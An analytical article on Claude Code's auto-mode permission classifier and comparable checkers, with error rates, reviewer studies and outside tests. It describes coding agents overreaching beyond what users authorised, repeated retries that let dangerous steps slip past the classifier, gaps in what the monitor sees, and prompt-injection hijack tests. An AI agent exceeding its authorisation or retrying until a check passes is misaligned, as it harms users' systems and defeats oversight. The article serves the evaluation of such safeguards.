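The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and it leaves out the results because a file or web page may contain text written to manipulate an AI. Including both also made the classifier worse at recognising overreaching actions. But when the agent cancels a computing job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

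### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage receives the same input and reasons step by step before it decides. The classifier blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
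|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only withdraw alarms, so it can reduce false alarms but not missed detections. It withdrew 95% of the first stage's false alarms and 11% of its correct alarms on the overreaching actions. If 100 in every million screened actions are dangerous, then for every million the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. It is worth using if missing a dangerous action does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

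The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. Nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% binomial interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which may make the measured rates optimistic. The 6.6% figure may be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number.

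In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. Under Anthropic's published configuration guide, such a general request does not count as consent, but a request that names the exact action does. Anthropic tried to fix these misses by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording made the classifier worse overall.

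### What a 0.4% false alarm rate means in a long session

If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 screened actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%. The first stage alone would raise an average of 17 false alarms over the same 200 actions.

If one screened action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier correctly blocks 83 actions in a million and wrongly blocks about 4,000, so about 2% of its blocks are correct. If one in 100 is dangerous, about two thirds of its blocks are correct. The true share of dangerous actions depends partly on how users phrase their requests. In tests for *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overreached when the request included a statement of consent, but it overreached in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement.

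The number of blocks is weak evidence of how many dangers the classifier catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if the false alarm rate were 0.4% and each session had 26 screened actions.

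### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide.

After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt. It cannot ignore alarms, as a security officer might soon do if 98% of them were false. Isolated false alarms also rarely disturb the user. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million, and it would take 5,000 screened actions on average to reach 20 in all. With the first stage alone, it would take only about 235. This is a reason to use the second stage even if each retry takes very little time and compute.

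In practice, blocks are not independent, because the classifier may block an agent every time it tries to reach an unfamiliar server that it legitimately needs. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The user can add this information in the settings.

Retries can also increase misses, a weakness shared by the taxiing aircraft's guard. If an agent keeps attempting the same dangerous step, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 43% within three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 98% within 20. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on the same step, the chance would stay at 17% however often the agent tried.

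The classifier's verdicts on the same actions vary. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds of verdicts on the same 24 unauthorised actions, in which the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16. Real agents should do better than the calculation suggests, because they often respond to a block by choosing a safer step. But Anthropic's published miss rates are per action, and the chance that a dangerous step eventually succeeds in a session could be higher.

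In March, runs with no user present ended when they reached the limit of three or 20 blocks. According to the current documentation, such runs now continue without the blocked action, so the number of attempts depends on how the agent responds.

### Human reviewers as the baseline

Auto mode's classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions. In March, Anthropic said that whether this is good enough depends on the alternative. By its account, auto mode is a large improvement for users who had switched off all approval requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. In August, the company published a study of how well people check actions.

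Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also include how many commands both caught and how many neither caught.

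| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check by the testers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16.

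The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers.

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and the gap between their results is far too large to be due to chance. The testers did not know what the study measured, so they had no reason to watch for dangerous commands more closely than usual. But they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them.

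The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. A reviewer who refused every command would have caught 100% of the planted ones, and the study gives no false alarm rate for the classifier or the reviewers to show how often they refused safe commands.

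Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most plans. Its other evidence is also limited. Users approved 97% of requests in ordinary use, which does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more if only one request in 10,000 were dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the figures do not show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

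Outside research supports the view that many developers approve actions without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Neither study measured how many dangerous actions a careful reviewer catches. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

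### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The first outside test of auto mode found much higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier and its exemptions together missed 81.0% of unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and raised false alarms on 19.8% of safe ones.

The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change. Similar items that belonged to someone else were often next to these. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them (56%) affected an item it was not allowed to change.

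| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Edited project files, so skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unsafe actions, because 51 of the 142 never reached it. Most of these arose because the test's simulated services kept their records in the project folder, so editing a record counted as deleting the stored file itself. In many real projects, no such file controls anything important. But some projects keep the settings of live systems there, and being able to undo an edit later may not protect those systems enough.

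Excluding these edits, the miss rate is still 70%, four times Anthropic's figure. The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones, so it did no better than blocking actions at random. When the requests concerned live systems instead of test systems, the overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75% and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%, much as if someone had lowered the alarm threshold.

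Retries may have inflated the false alarm rate, because Ji and colleagues counted each blocked attempt separately. Labelling mistakes explain little of the miss rate. A language model labelled each action by comparing it with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. At that rate, the person would disagree with about 30 of all 253 labels. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

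Ji and colleagues describe their result as a sign of how much the workload matters and do not dispute Anthropic's 17%. Their requests were deliberately ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. But auto mode is also meant to handle ambiguous requests. Anthropic's examples of what it should block include an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name.

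### Rules that nobody had stated

To look for the cause of the misses, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, each with its own permission checker. The agents attempted 143 unauthorised actions. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted.

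The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and submitted the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Unlike changing the threshold, this reduced both false alarms and misses, because the checkers now had information that distinguished the two kinds of action. Missing rules therefore explain most of the misses in these tests better than poor reasoning does.

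Stating the scope also helped the agents. When they repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, they attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated scope was always correct and complete. Ordinary users may forget a restriction or not know that they need one.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar effect with written policies. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised one model's detection rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut needless interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. The tests used synthetic data, and Beno works for the company Agent Approve.

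When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten of 24 to one. But among 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. The new model had refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the lower miss rate did not mean the classifier had improved.

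Even with the scope stated, a checker may need more information about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier command. When nine models were tested under a common procedure, checkers given the rules but not those results missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations. With the results, they missed 4%. Claude Code withholds command results from its checker to keep out manipulative text that could cause misses, but this makes misses due to missing information more likely.

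Some effects of a command cannot be seen in any text the classifier receives. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, paired 102 dangerous tasks with safe twins that used the same request and command but different program code. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so these are not figures for the product as sold. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then judges what changed. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

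### Error rates of comparable products

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Auto-review, the permission checker in Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, and sends an action for review only if the action has to leave that area. In an example from the company's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the checker refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

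The checker missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions and refused 0.9% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic. OpenAI reports that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, but this share includes the 9,280 that needed no review. Refusals are about 14 times as common among reviewed actions as among all actions. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 real actions included any that skip the classifier. If they did, the false alarm rate per screened action is higher than 0.4%.

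Codex's checker missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions when requests were ambiguous. As with auto mode, this miss rate is far higher than the company's own figure. The misses were partly due to how the checker weighed risk against permission. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those 76, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

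Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare the two products using web pages and files that contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. The firm ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with all of Claude Code's checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks on which to measure how many the classifier would stop. Against Codex without its checker, 19.0% of attacks succeeded, so Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so that figure may already have been out of date.
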